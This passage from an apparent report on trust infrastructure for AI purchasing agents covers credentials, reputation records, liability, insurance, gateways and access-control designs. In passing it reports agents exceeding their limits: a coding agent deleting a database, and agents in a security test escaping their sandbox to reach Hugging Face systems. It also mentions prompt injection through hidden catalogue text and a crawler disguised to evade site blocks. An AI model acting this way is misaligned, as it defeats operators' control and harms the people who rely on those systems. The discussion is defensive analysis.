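|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | All copies share the record, as do strangers' agents on the same model | The record ends | The record continues | The record continues |
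| Configuration (model, instructions and tools) | Exact copies share the record | The record ends | The record ends | The record continues until the new owner changes something |
| Key | Copies share the record only if they share the key | The record continues | The record continues | The record goes to whoever receives the key |
| Operator | The record covers every copy the operator runs | The record continues | The record continues | The record stays with the seller |

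Whether to attach the record to the agent's configuration or to its operator depends on which failure worries the supplier. If the agent ordered the wrong laptop, the fault probably lies in its configuration, and another company's exact copy would be likely to make the same mistake. If the buyer never paid, the fault lies with the operator, and switching to a new AI model won't make the operator more honest. A swindler could copy a well-regarded agent and gain its reputation if the record were attached only to the configuration. But a record attached only to the operator wouldn't show that last week's update made the agent worse.

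The supplier can record the configuration, key and operator with each order, as far as it can verify them, and decide later how to group the orders for a particular question. An agent that changed models would then start a new record for competence but keep its existing record for payment. These records are only as reliable as the credentials behind them, and without attestation the supplier has only the buyer's word for the configuration.

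Selling an agent creates a problem under ERC-8004 because the registry files ratings under the agent's number. When the owner transfers the token, the registry erases the agent's payment address, but the new owner acquires the ratings. Not every transfer is a sale. One account associated with a platform called Nookplot registered 6,975 identities on Base and transferred nearly all of them to separate addresses. The blockchain records each transfer, so a cautious supplier could discount ratings from before it. But the supplier would see no transfer if the owner instead handed over its private key or sold the whole company.

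Letting owners sell their names can have benefits. Friedman and Resnick cite two economic models by Steven Tadelis. In one, names pass from more skilled to less skilled owners, which makes a good name less informative but not worthless. In the other, owners have a reason to behave well even on their last order because they can sell their names privately. That incentive depends on future customers continuing to trust the name after the sale, so a registry that cancelled every record on transfer would remove it.

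### Recognising an agent by its behaviour

Behaviour can also serve as evidence of identity. If a provider claims to run a particular model, a customer can send the same questions to the service and to a trusted copy of that model, then compare the answers. Because a model's answers are partly random, the comparison has to be statistical.

In an invented example, the claimed model answers "yes" to a question 80% of the time, while a cheaper substitute does so 40% of the time. The customer asks 20 times and accepts the claim if at least 12 answers are "yes". This test wrongly rejects the genuine model about 1% of the time and accepts the substitute about 6% of the time. Twenty answers are enough because the customer can choose a question on which the two models differ, whereas detecting rare failures takes thousands.

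In 2024 Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin used a test of this kind to compare commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with the weights Meta had published. Answers from 11 of the 31 endpoints differed detectably from those of the published models. A difference doesn't prove fraud, because compressing the model or changing a setting can also alter its answers.

Ramil and colleagues would make such comparisons continuously, checking an agent's measured behaviour against what its declared model should produce. Their design does not depend on secure hardware, so it could cover agents on ordinary machines. It would also reduce dependence on the credential's issuer, who might have certified the wrong model by mistake or under an attacker's control.

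A dishonest operator could forward any test questions it recognises to the genuine model, as with AgentDID's watermark check. Using ordinary work as the test would make that harder, but ordinary work may reveal little. Two models that place sensible orders for laptops look the same to the supplier, which can't ask the purchasing agent arbitrary questions and compare its answers with a trusted copy's. If the orders suddenly get worse, the supplier can't tell whether the buyer has changed the model or the same model has met a new kind of invoice, but it has good reason to reduce the agent's credit in both cases.

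## Can an answerable operator replace evidence about the agent?

The best case for relying on credentials alone is that a supplier that could always recover its losses would have little reason to keep a record of the purchasing agent's conduct. The certificate identifies a company, and a court can make that company pay for what its agent does. The company therefore has good reason to test the agent, watch it and switch it off if it misbehaves, and the supplier doesn't need to know how it does so. Lin and colleagues' demand for a liable human behind every agent rests on similar reasoning.

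The arrangement also leaves checking the agent to the party that can do it most easily. The buyer can read its agent's instructions and logs and run as many tests as it likes, while the supplier sees only the orders.

### How large a temptation can a penalty offset?

Gary Becker's 1968 analysis of crime and punishment implies that a penalty deters an operator from cheating only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain. If a cheating operator has probability q of being caught and made to pay an amount S, its expected penalty is qS. With q = 0.05 and S = 100,000 dollars, that is 5,000 dollars. A buyer that keeps ten laptops without paying gains 10,000 dollars, so the penalty would have to be more than twice as likely or more than twice as large to deter it.

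Civil courts usually order compensation rather than a multiple of the loss. If the most the buyer can be made to pay is the 10,000 dollars it already owed, any chance of escaping makes cheating profitable, apart from legal costs and lost trade. The supplier will almost certainly notice an unpaid invoice, so q depends mainly on whether it can collect. For harm that is hard to trace, such as an agent passing the supplier's confidential prices to a competitor, q is probably much lower.

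Many bad orders will be mistakes rather than thefts, and liability can reduce mistakes by giving the buyer a financial reason to check orders. Suppose a person could check each order for 5 dollars, and checking would cut bad orders from one in 200 to one in 1,000. If the buyer always has to cover the supplier's loss of 9,990 dollars, each check saves the buyer about 40 dollars on average, so it will pay for the checks. If the buyer has to cover the loss in only one case in 20, each check saves it about 2 dollars, so it won't pay for them. The buyer has to know both failure rates to make this decision, so the buyer, rather than the supplier, needs the behavioural evidence.

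### Malware with valid signatures

Windows programs have long carried credentials of this kind. A certificate authority checks a software publisher's identity before issuing the certificate the publisher uses to sign its programs. The signature is meant to show that the named publisher released the program and that nobody has altered it since.

In *Certified Malware* (2017), Kim, Kwon and Dumitras looked for malware among 153,853 signed files. They counted a file only if at least 20 antivirus products flagged it, which left 325. Of these, 189 had correct signatures, and 109 of those signatures were still valid. This strict rule finds only obvious malware, so the figures do not show how common signed malware was.

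Malware makers have avoided answering for their code by signing it with certificates that name other companies. Kim and colleagues found 72 certificates whose keys attackers had probably stolen and 27 that authorities had issued to people impersonating real companies. In both situations the certificate named an innocent firm, so anyone who sued that firm would have sued another victim. Eight publishers confirmed the thefts, and five of them had not known about them.

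The attackers took steps to keep their own names off the certificates, which partly supports the accountability argument. But makers of adware and similar unwanted programs typically signed with certificates issued to them in the normal way, so being named did not stop them from distributing such software.

The problem has since grown. In *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 11,797 certificates from public certificate authorities that had signed malware. The authorities had revoked only 17.56% of them. A one-year certificate from DigiCert, a large authority, cost 539 dollars. If losing the certificate were the only penalty and the chance of being caught equalled the revocation rate, the expected penalty would be about 95 dollars. Prosecution would add to that only if the name on the certificate led to the culprit.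 Buyers could also get certificates from underground dealers. Kozák, Gates and colleagues (2018) studied four such dealers in *Issued for Abuse*.

Certificate authorities often confirm that a company exists by checking local registers, and false entries are easier to get into some registers than others. Armenia was the second most common country of address among the invented companies that Zhao and colleagues identified, but ranked 85th among publishers of harmless software. A legal name on an agent's credential would depend on the same registers.

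### Phishing sites with valid certificates

Website certificates are a weaker test because most of them were never meant to identify a responsible party. The ordinary kind confirms that the site controls its domain name and lets the browser encrypt the connection, but it doesn't show who owns the site. Many users thought it meant more. Bitdefender reports that in Google's 2021 research, only 11% of Chrome users correctly understood the browser's padlock icon, which Chrome replaced in 2023.

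Phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, soon acquired certificates too. Anderson, in *49% of All Phishing Sites Have SSL Certificates and Display Green Padlock*, cites figures from the security company PhishLabs showing that about 5% had one in the third quarter of 2016 and 49% two years later. By early 2021 the share was 83%, according to APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 1st Quarter 2021* (2021). In *PhiShark2026*, Çolhak, Demirkıran and colleagues (2026) obtained certificate data in 95.4% of their 33,387 scans of phishing sites and 98.6% of their scans of harmless ones. Those percentages measure successful data collection rather than use of encryption, but they suggest that having a certificate is now almost no evidence that a site is honest.

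Extended Validation (EV) certificates are a fairer test of accountability. To get one, a company must prove its legal name, address and registration. According to the industry's rules for issuing them, CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Extended Validation Guidelines* (2026), one of their purposes is to help the authorities take legal action against the named company. PhishLabs found only 11 phishing sites with EV certificates in early 2021, and all 11 were legitimate sites that had been hacked. Perhaps criminals avoided a credential that could lead the police to them. They may also have seen no reason to pay for one when a free certificate deceived people equally well.

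Issuers decline to vouch for the conduct of companies, even those they have investigated this closely. The guidelines state that EV certificates focus on identity, "not on the behavior of the Subject", and give no assurance that the company is honest, obeys the law or is safe to deal with.

### Identity checks in banking

Banks know far more about their customers than a certificate authority knows about a website, yet US regulators do not rely on identity alone to deter misuse. Under rules that date from 2003, a bank must verify enough about a new customer to form a reasonable belief that it knows who the customer is. Since May 2018, the US Treasury's financial crimes agency has also explicitly required banks to understand what each account is for and to monitor its transactions for suspicious activity.

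TD Bank neglected the second duty. According to the US Department of Justice, the bank's automated monitoring did not cover 92% of its transaction volume between January 2018 and April 2024, about $18.3 trillion, and three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts. The bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion. Its identity checks failed too, since the laundering involved bribed employees and accounts in other people's names. But the payments looked strange, and monitoring could have caught them whatever name was on the account.

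Britain's experience with payment fraud offers more support for relying on liability. In 2023 fraudsters tricked people into sending £459.7 million by bank transfer, according to the trade body UK Finance. Much of it went to accounts whose holders a British bank had identified, but the holders were often "money mules" who had passed the money on and had little left to recover. Since 7 October 2024 the Payment Systems Regulator has required banks to reimburse most victims, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. The receiving bank can pay its share and monitor the account, and being liable gives it a reason to monitor.

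### What changes when the caller is an agent

A penalty acts on the operator, which then has to change what its agent does. This is straightforward if the buyer has been ordering laptops it never meant to pay for. It is harder if nobody foresaw the failure, as at PocketOS, where a coding agent deleted a database during a routine task. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) replies that the law generally requires only that the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about. After enough published incidents, every operator ought to know that agents sometimes exceed their instructions.

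That settles who should pay, but not how the operator can prevent the next failure. If no precaution is effective, the operator can only use the agent less or treat the payments as a running cost. The supplier may be content with either, as long as it is paid.

An operator may be unable to pay the damages a court orders, which the legal economist Steven Shavell called the judgment-proof problem in 1986. A company with 3,000 dollars can lose only 3,000 dollars, whatever the court orders. If the chance of having to pay is q = 0.05, the threat deters misconduct only when the gain is no more than 150 dollars. Anyone who expects to cause large losses can set up a small company to run the agent.

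Partial recovery may not be enough for the supplier either. Its genuine buyer's agent places one bad order in 200, and the sale at the thin margin was worthwhile on the assumption that the supplier could reliably recover 9,000 of the 9,990 dollars it loses on a bad order. If it succeeds only half the time, its average loss is 5,490 dollars, and the lowest acceptable probability of a good order becomes

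$$\frac{5{,}490}{10 + 5{,}490} \approx 0.998$$

The agent's 0.995 is too low. To make up for that, recovery would have to succeed about 89% of the time, even with no legal fees. Suing a buyer in another country could easily cost more than the claim is worth.

Many credentials do not lead to a liable party. A SPIFFE ID names a process in a domain whose name the operator made up, and an OAuth client may be a platform that runs agents for thousands of customers. Blycha and colleagues write that current protocols can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose a public registry that would tie each agent to a legal person. Gong (2026) notes in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that a software agent cannot act as a counterparty in regulated finance until institutions have checked the customer and allocated liability. In decentralised finance,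 which runs on smart contracts, an agent needs only a blockchain account.

Companies have begun to build the missing parts. Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability* describes two protocols from 2026. The Legal Context Protocol, from the American Arbitration Association and partners including Google and IBM, lets agents find and verify a deal's terms, governing law and dispute procedure. The other, x401, lets a service demand proof of who authorised an agent. If the supplier used both, it would know whom to pursue and where, but not whether that party could pay.

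### Proving what the agent did

To recover anything, the supplier must also show that the buyer owes the money. If the buyer has failed to pay, a signed order, a delivery receipt and a bank statement without the payment would probably be enough, and the supplier holds all three. The supplier therefore still needs behavioural evidence after the event, but can collect it without knowing anything about the agent's past.

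Other disputes need much more. If the manager claims that the agent ordered the wrong laptops because the supplier's catalogue contained a hidden instruction, someone has to establish what the agent read before it ordered. The buyer may have the only log of this, and can edit it or fail to keep it. Speakers at a panel covered in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026) pointed out that existing law on delegation developed around human representatives such as estate agents, and that such cases are decided by comparing evidence about the transaction with the applicable rules. Gong similarly wants investigators to be able to reconstruct every economic action an agent takes.

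### The law in late 2026

Courts can hold someone to an agent's orders without deciding whether the agent is a person. Most US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knew of or reviewed what they did. The buyer therefore can't get out of the laptop order merely because nobody read it. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, the agent's action must still be legally attributable to the party being bound. Both laws are older than language models, and neither settles what happens when a stranger's text has hijacked the agent.

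In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The decision was on a small claim and does not bind other courts, but it fits the accountability argument well because the operator was solvent, the loss was modest, and the customer's screenshot of the conversation provided a clear record.

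California has barred a similar defence by statute. Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of its Civil Code has prevented defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute whether the system caused the harm or whether anyone could have foreseen it, so the injured party needs evidence on both points.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defects, without proof of fault. If a manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when a court orders it to, the court presumes that the product was defective, which weakens the incentive to delete or withhold unfavourable logs. But the Directive compensates individuals for injury, damaged property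 and lost private data. It does not cover a company's purely financial losses, so the supplier would have to pursue its unpaid invoice under national contract law. In 2025 the European Commission abandoned a separate proposal on fault-based liability for AI.

Larger questions about liability are still before the courts. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California allowed a claim to proceed in July 2024 that the maker of an AI tool for screening job applicants had acted as the employers' agent, which could make the maker liable as well as the employers. The judge did not find Workday liable. According to Blycha and colleagues, California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over several alleged cyberattacks involving its agents, claiming that the company had tested powerful models without adequate safeguards. Blycha and colleagues call it "a live legal question" whether those who deploy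 agents should be strictly liable, even if they took every reasonable care. Under strict liability, the supplier would not have to prove carelessness but would still have to prove that the agent caused the loss.

### Bonds, stakes and insurance

An operator can make its promise to pay more believable by posting a bond. It deposits money with a third party, which pays the supplier if the operator breaks the agreement. The supplier then doesn't have to worry that the operator is insolvent or abroad, as long as the bond covers every unpaid order. If the operator orders ten laptops a day at about 1,000 dollars each, on 30 days' credit, the bond must be about 300,000 dollars.

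A bond does not make cheating easier to detect. If the buyer has only a 5% chance of losing the bond when it cheats, deterring a 10,000-dollar theft takes a bond of 200,000 dollars. At an interest rate of 5%, tying up that money costs the buyer 10,000 dollars a year. If good records raise the chance of losing the bond to 90%, a bond of about 11,100 dollars is enough.

Staking is the blockchain version, in which a smart contract holds the deposit and confiscates some or all of it after a breach. It works well on Ethereum, where the computers that validate transactions each stake at least 32 ether, the network's currency. A validator that signs two conflicting blocks loses part of its stake, and the two signatures are complete proof of the offence. Signatures cannot prove that a purchasing agent ordered laptops its manager did not want, so someone has to report that to the smart contract. An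 honest buyer then risks losing its stake to a supplier that lies.

With insurance, the operator doesn't have to lock up the full amount, but the insurer has to set a price. Before expenses and profit, the price of covering one laptop order is the probability of a bad order times the supplier's loss of 9,990 dollars. An agent that fails once in 1,000 orders costs about 10 dollars an order to insure, and one that fails once in 100 costs about 100, but the insurer may not be able to tell them apart by their certificates.

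Suppose the insurer sees only the certificates, and its customers are split evenly between the two kinds of agent. It would have to charge everyone about 55 dollars. Operators of the better agents would pay 55 dollars to cover a 10-dollar risk, so many would leave. The remaining customers would mostly be operators of bad agents, and the price would rise towards 100 dollars. Economists call this adverse selection. The insurer can avoid it only by finding out which agents fail less, through tests, claims histories or monitoring.

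The young market for AI insurance seems to work this way. Armilla, a start-up that began selling cover through Lloyd's of London in 2025, assesses how well a customer's model performs and pays out if the model's performance later deteriorates. Other insurers have been more reluctant. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. One difficulty is that a fault in a widely used model could produce claims from many customers at once.

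Credit cards show how the supplier could do without a record. A shop accepts a stranger's card without seeing their credit history because the issuing bank, which does see it, normally pays. If an insurer guaranteed the purchasing agent's orders in the same way, the supplier could rely on the insurer's signature alone, and the insurer would need the evidence about the agent instead.

### When liability is enough

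Some sales need no such guarantee. Suppose an established company's agent orders office chairs for 100 dollars that cost the supplier 80. If the supplier could recover nothing from a bad order, it should accept when the chance of a good order is above 0.8. If it can expect to recover 90% of its loss, because the company is solvent and the order is signed, the average loss on a bad order drops to 8 dollars and the threshold to 8/28, or about 0.29, which almost any agent would meet. The supplier needs to verify the company's name and keep the paperwork, but it can ignore how the agent has behaved elsewhere. If the agent ordered the wrong chairs, the company can send them back.

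Most everyday purchases between established firms are probably closer to the chairs than to laptops at a 10-dollar margin, so the accountability argument deserves to be taken seriously. It gets weaker as the possible loss approaches what the operator owns, and it provides little reassurance when money can't repair the damage. If the purchasing agent leaks the supplier's confidential prices, a court can award compensation but can't make the prices secret again. Before sharing those prices, the supplier would want to know how the agent had handled other companies' secrets.

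## How are credentials and evidence of behaviour combined in practice?

Suppose the supplier makes every order pass through a gateway, a program in front of its ordering service. The gateway can check an agent's credentials, look up its record and limit what a bad order could cost, so the supplier doesn't have to rely on just one of these.

### One order through the gateway

The purchasing agent orders ten laptops for 10,000 dollars, and they cost the supplier 9,990. Its 120 previous orders with this supplier all went well.

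The gateway starts with the agent's certificate and has the agent prove that it holds the matching private key. Without this check, anyone could claim the agent's 120 good orders by typing its name.

The gateway then checks that the access token covers an order of this size. Without this check, the supplier might accept an order that the buyer never authorised its agent to place, and the buyer could reasonably refuse to pay despite the agent's good record.

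The supplier then checks the agent's record. After 120 orders without a failure, the expected success rate is 121/122, or about 0.992. A supplier that ignored the record would treat this agent the same as a newcomer or an agent that failed to pay last week.

Making this sale on full credit requires a rate of at least 0.999. At 0.992, the supplier would lose about 72 dollars on average. The gateway therefore applies a spending limit that lets the buyer owe at most 1,000 dollars at any time, so the buyer has to pay the other 9,000 in advance. With that limit, the supplier makes an average profit of about 1.80 dollars, and the order goes through.

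The gateway logs the signed order, the token and the decision so that the supplier can prove its claim in a dispute and the order counts towards the agent's record. The last 1,000 dollars is not due for thirty days, so the log entry stays incomplete until then, and the record runs about a month behind the agent's conduct. The limit on unpaid debt protects the supplier in the meantime.

When the payment arrives, the gateway counts the order as good. If the payment doesn't arrive, or the buyer reports that the agent's key was stolen, the gateway lowers the limit or refuses further orders. Without this step, a token would keep working until it expired, whatever the agent did after receiving it.

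Both the record and the limit depend on the identity check. If the supplier gave every agent 1,000 dollars of credit without checking who operated it, a buyer with a hundred agents could owe 100,000 dollars.

### Access decisions that use recent behaviour

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) described much of this arrangement in 2020 in *Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207). "Zero trust" means that a system does not trust a request merely because it comes from inside the company's network. A policy engine decides whether to grant access, and an enforcement point, such as the supplier's gateway, carries out the decision. Besides the caller's identity, the policy engine can use the caller's behaviour, the state of its device and reports of new threats.

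Some policy engines judge each request on its own, while others also consider the caller's recent history. NIST gives the example of a human resources employee who normally opens 20 to 30 staff records a day. If the employee suddenly requests more than 100, an engine that uses history can raise an alert, even though the employee has permission to open all of them. The supplier could do the same with a purchasing agent that usually places three orders a day and suddenly places forty.

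Counting orders would not catch a hijacked agent that places one order of the usual size for delivery to a thief. The gateway could also flag new addresses, but then it would stop legitimate orders to any new office the buyer opened.

NIST's document also briefly discusses software agents. It warns that an attacker might induce an agent to do something the attacker has no permission to do, another case of the confused deputy problem. It leaves open how such agents should authenticate themselves.

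One version of zero trust uses an agent's history, so Sharma and colleagues are unfair to it when they describe zero trust as a series of yes-or-no decisions about identity and permission. But they are right that companies rarely share this history with each other. A gateway that relies on the supplier's own logs cannot detect that the agent ordered the wrong goods from another supplier that morning.

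### Telling other services to cut an agent off

The Shared Signals Framework gives companies a standard way to send each other such warnings. The OpenID Foundation approved it as a final specification in September 2025, together with the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), which defines many of the messages.

Suppose the buyer discovers that a thief has copied the purchasing agent's token. The supplier's gateway has already subscribed to events about this agent, so the buyer's identity server sends it a signed notice that the agent's session has ended. The notice identifies the session and may give a reason. The gateway checks the signature, closes the session and refuses further orders that use the token.

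Other CAEP messages report that someone has changed a credential, that a device no longer complies with company policy, or that a caller's risk level has moved between low, medium and high. The recipient decides how to respond. A pencil supplier might ignore a rise from low to medium, while the laptop supplier might start asking for payment in advance.

A signal is more useful the longer the token would otherwise have lasted. A thief who placed one 10,000-dollar order an hour could order 240,000 dollars of goods before a 24-hour token expired, but could place only one order with a fifteen-minute token. Short-lived tokens also limit losses from thefts that nobody has noticed, when there is not yet any reason to send a signal.

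Signals work less well when the buyer itself is dishonest, because it has no reason to report its own fraud. The supplier must also be careful whose signals it accepts, because a competitor could lock the buyer out with a false warning. A sensible rule is to accept an order to end a session only from the organisation that vouched for the agent, and to treat other companies' complaints as evidence to weigh.

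### A verified crawler that lost its status

Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, had to weigh such evidence in August 2025. It keeps a list of verified bots, which are automated visitors that their operators have declared and that Cloudflare can recognise by their requests. Many websites let these bots in automatically. Perplexity, an AI search company, had a crawler on the list.

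Cloudflare's customers complained that Perplexity was still reading their pages after they had blocked it. To test this, Cloudflare registered new domains that no search engine had indexed and posted the standard notice telling all crawlers to stay away. When it asked Perplexity about the sites, it received detailed answers. According to Cloudflare, when a site blocked the declared crawler, Perplexity used an undeclared one that was disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser and came from addresses outside Perplexity's published range. Cloudflare estimated that the undeclared crawler made 3 to 6 million requests a day and the declared one 20 to 25 million. It removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began to block the undeclared traffic.

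Perplexity replied that its assistant is not a crawler. It said the assistant fetches a page because a user has just asked a question, much as a browser would, and does not store the page to train models. It also accused Cloudflare of attributing to it millions of requests from BrowserBase, a service that runs browsers in the cloud. Perplexity said it made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through BrowserBase.

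The reply raises reasonable doubt about the estimate of 3 to 6 million, which depended on Cloudflare's ability to recognise undeclared traffic. It is a weaker response to the test with new domains, because Cloudflare knew which service it had asked and what the site had forbidden. It is fair to ask whether a site's notice to crawlers should bind an assistant acting for one user, but credentials could not settle that question.

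Nobody disputed that the declared crawler belonged to Perplexity, but Cloudflare withdrew its verified status because it believed the company was also crawling under another name. Verification gave Cloudflare a status it could withdraw, but doing so affected only the traffic identified as Perplexity's. Cloudflare needed separate rules, based on behaviour, to block the rest. It also had a commercial interest in the case, since it sells tools for blocking AI crawlers and had recently begun to offer websites a way to charge them.

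### Permission for a single task

A gateway can also check whether an action belongs to the agent's current job. AGNTCY, an open-source project that builds identity and discovery tools for agents, describes in *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* how far this is possible for agents that communicate through A2A.

AGNTCY's current software lets an administrator write rules for particular tools. A rule can allow a call, deny it or require a person's approval. The software applies the rules each time an agent calls a tool, so a change takes effect on the next call, without waiting for the agent's token to be renewed. But the permission belongs to the agent rather than to the task, so an agent that is allowed to place orders can place one when it is supposed to be comparing prices.

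A2A lets an agent pause a task and ask for authorisation. If the purchasing agent has delegated work to another agent, the request can pass back through the chain to the manager. The protocol does not define what the manager's approval permits, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. It does forbid agents from assuming that an approval covers later messages in the same task.

AGNTCY lists three pieces that developers still have to build, including a way for an A2A message to name the operation it requests. At present the receiving agent has to infer the operation from ordinary text, so a gateway between two agents has no named action to compare with its rules. Under the proposal, a sender would declare an operation such as "place an order". The declaration could only narrow what the sender was already allowed to do, so that an agent could not gain authority by claiming it.

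Developers also need to connect AGNTCY's approval rules to A2A's paused state, so that a call requiring approval pauses the task instead of failing. Finally, they need a standard permission that names the agent, task, action and resource, and expires when the task ends.

Even with all of this in place, a permitted order could still be unwanted. AGNTCY acknowledges that the objective is free-form prose, which helps the person who approves the action, but downstream services can't test a call against it.

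AGNTCY supports its case with an OpenAI security test in which agents escaped their restricted environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It says the agents could reach those systems because permissions were attached to the agent instead of the task. That can be only part of the explanation, because AGNTCY also says the agents escaped by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, and narrower permissions restrict an agent only where something checks them.

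### Limits that lower the evidence required

The gateway accepted the laptop order because of the credit limit. A limit supplements credentials and records by reducing how much the supplier needs to know.

Let C be the most that the buyer may owe on an order and G the supplier's profit. The buyer pays everything above C in advance, so if it never pays the rest, the supplier loses C − G. Putting this loss into the acceptance threshold gives

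$$p > \frac{C-G}{C} = 1-\frac{G}{C}$$

For the laptops, G is 10 dollars. The last column below uses the same neutral starting assumption as the earlier calculation for a clean record.

| Most the buyer may owe | Loss on a bad order | Acceptance threshold | Clean orders needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $9,990 | 0.999 | 998 |
| $1,000 | $990 | 0.99 | 98 |
| $500 | $490 | 0.98 | 48 |
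| $100 | $90 | 0.90 | 8 |

The track record required shrinks almost in proportion to the credit. At 100 orders a day, the purchasing agent would need about ten days to qualify for full credit and an hour or two for 100 dollars of credit.

Limiting the size of the order does not lower the threshold. If the supplier sold only one laptop at a time on credit, it would risk 999 dollars to earn 1, and the threshold would still be 0.999. Smaller orders protect the supplier from ruin and let it learn while risking less money, but a limit lowers the threshold only if it reduces the possible loss by a larger proportion than the profit.

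Payment in advance also transfers risk to the buyer, who has to trust the supplier with 9,000 dollars. A third party could hold the money until the laptops arrive, but its fee might exceed the 10-dollar profit.

Making an action reversible is another way to lower the loss. Suppose the supplier holds each order for a day and sends the manager a receipt. If the manager cancels nine out of ten bad orders, at a cost of 20 dollars each, the supplier's average loss on a bad order is

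$$0.9 \times 20 + 0.1 \times 9{,}990 = 1{,}017$$

and the threshold drops to about 0.990. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions works on the same principle. The delay helps with mistakes and hijackings, but not with a buyer that never meant to pay, because that buyer would happily confirm the order.

*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) is a briefing for senior managers by a partner in the consultancy Public Digital. It recommends spending caps, fresh confirmation for unusual actions, receipts and a way to undo actions. Loosemore argues that organisations need these partly because many agents will arrive without credentials of their own. An agent that works through a customer's browser may look exactly like the customer. He therefore advises services to treat a valid login as evidence that someone controls the account, not as proof that a person performed the action. A spending cap on the account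 applies whether a person or an agent is using it.

Caps work best for losses that the supplier can measure and add up. They do little to protect confidential prices, but the supplier can limit what it reveals, for instance by quoting only for the laptops the agent has asked about.

### Four recent designs

Several designs from 2026 combine credentials and evidence of behaviour in different proportions. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* puts a checkpoint in front of each organisation's agents. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a set of security layers to run alongside protocols such as A2A. *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) describes MolTrust, a system that Kroehl's own company operates. Sharma and colleagues propose published trust levels for tools in mobile phone networks, and these levels depend on observed conduct more directly than the other designs do.

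| Design | What it checks in advance | What conduct can change | Testing so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ATI* | Key, certificate, model, tools and prompt | It blocks forbidden tool calls, but past conduct earns an agent nothing | Simulation of 14 attacks with five mostly small, older models |
| InterSAGE, by Zou and colleagues | Developer, code, operator, setting and permissions | Nothing automatic, though it keeps signed logs | None reported |
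| MolTrust, by Kroehl | Key and signed permission | A trust score based on past dealings | In use with dozens of agents, but untested against a large attack |
| Telecom trust states, by Sharma and colleagues | The tool's registration, followed by a learning period | The tool's level of access | Simulation with assumed delays |

*ATI* reports the most informative test. With no defences, the agents' own refusals stopped 43% of attacks. Adding identity checks raised that to 49%, then checks on the issuing organisation to 61%, attestation to 76%, and rules on tool calls to 84%. On the 11 attacks run at every stage, the share stopped rose from 40% to 80%. Ordinary tasks succeeded about as often as they did without the defences, and the checks took less than 0.2 milliseconds per request.

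These increases do not measure how much each kind of check is worth in general. The researchers chose the attacks, and several of them, such as an expired certificate, correspond exactly to one check. If more of the attacks had been prompt injections, which the checks did not affect, the whole system would have looked weaker. *ATI*'s signed log also exposes any change to an old entry but not the removal of the latest ones, so an operator could delete a recent bad order undetected.

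InterSAGE is stricter about permissions. If the purchasing agent may spend up to 15,000 dollars and the supplier's agent may accept orders of up to 12,000, their session can cover no more than 12,000, even if someone misconfigures the policy software. Zou and colleagues treat an agent's misuse of permissions it holds as a failure of the language model, outside the protocol's scope. This is reasonable for a protocol, but it excludes the harm that most worries a supplier whose customer is properly identified. They leave detailed proofs and performance tests to later papers.

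MolTrust most resembles the supplier's gateway. In Kroehl's sample permission, a shopping agent may place orders at one address, between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m., and only with parties whose trust score is at least 60. It may spend up to 250,000 USDC (a digital currency pegged to the dollar) per transaction and make 20 transactions an hour. If the 250,000 is in whole dollars, the agent could spend 60 million a day within the rules, because the sample sets no limit on total spending.

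MolTrust's trust score draws on records that both parties to a deal have signed. Kroehl argues that the second signature makes false records harder to create, because a forger would have to steal someone's key. But an operator's own agents can sign for each other, so MolTrust depends on its other defences, such as a penalty for agents whose endorsements come from fewer than three lines of business. Kroehl acknowledges that nobody has tested the thresholds used in these defences under attack.

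He also asks how outsiders can check that the owner of a marketplace or list follows its own admission rules, a question the Perplexity dispute illustrates. He proposes a calculation that anyone can repeat from public data, which tests whether enough independent organisations have adopted a shared convention and whether any of them has too much weight. This calculation would not show whether the owner had treated a particular excluded agent fairly. MolTrust's signed decisions on individual requests are more useful for that, provided the owner publishes the rule and the facts it applied.

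Sharma and colleagues give each tool one of six states: learning, trusted, monitored, restricted, revoked or deregistered. A tool loses standing if its recommendations drift from approved settings, if it touches equipment outside its remit, or if network performance drops after it acts. A restricted tool can read data but not change anything.

The rules may go too far in protecting trusted tools from hasty revocation. A trusted tool has to pass through the monitored and restricted states before it can be revoked, with a default minimum of 24 hours in one and 4 in the other. It can therefore keep making changes for at least a day, however badly it behaves, unless the operator rewrites the policy. A new tool that commits a critical violation loses access immediately. A supplier would want the same emergency stop for an established customer's agent, since that agent probably has the most credit.

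When a tool's standing falls, the system also marks down other tools that depend on it. In the simulations, at the milder penalty settings, about 37% of these downgrades hit tools whose own behaviour had not worsened. The simulations also suggest that sharing warnings matters more than standardising them. The number of services affected before containment fell from 7.71 with no trust system to 3.24 when companies exchanged warnings through private connections, and to 3.01 under the proposed standard. A standard would still save work, because each company would build one connection rather than one per partner.

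### NIST's position after its consultation

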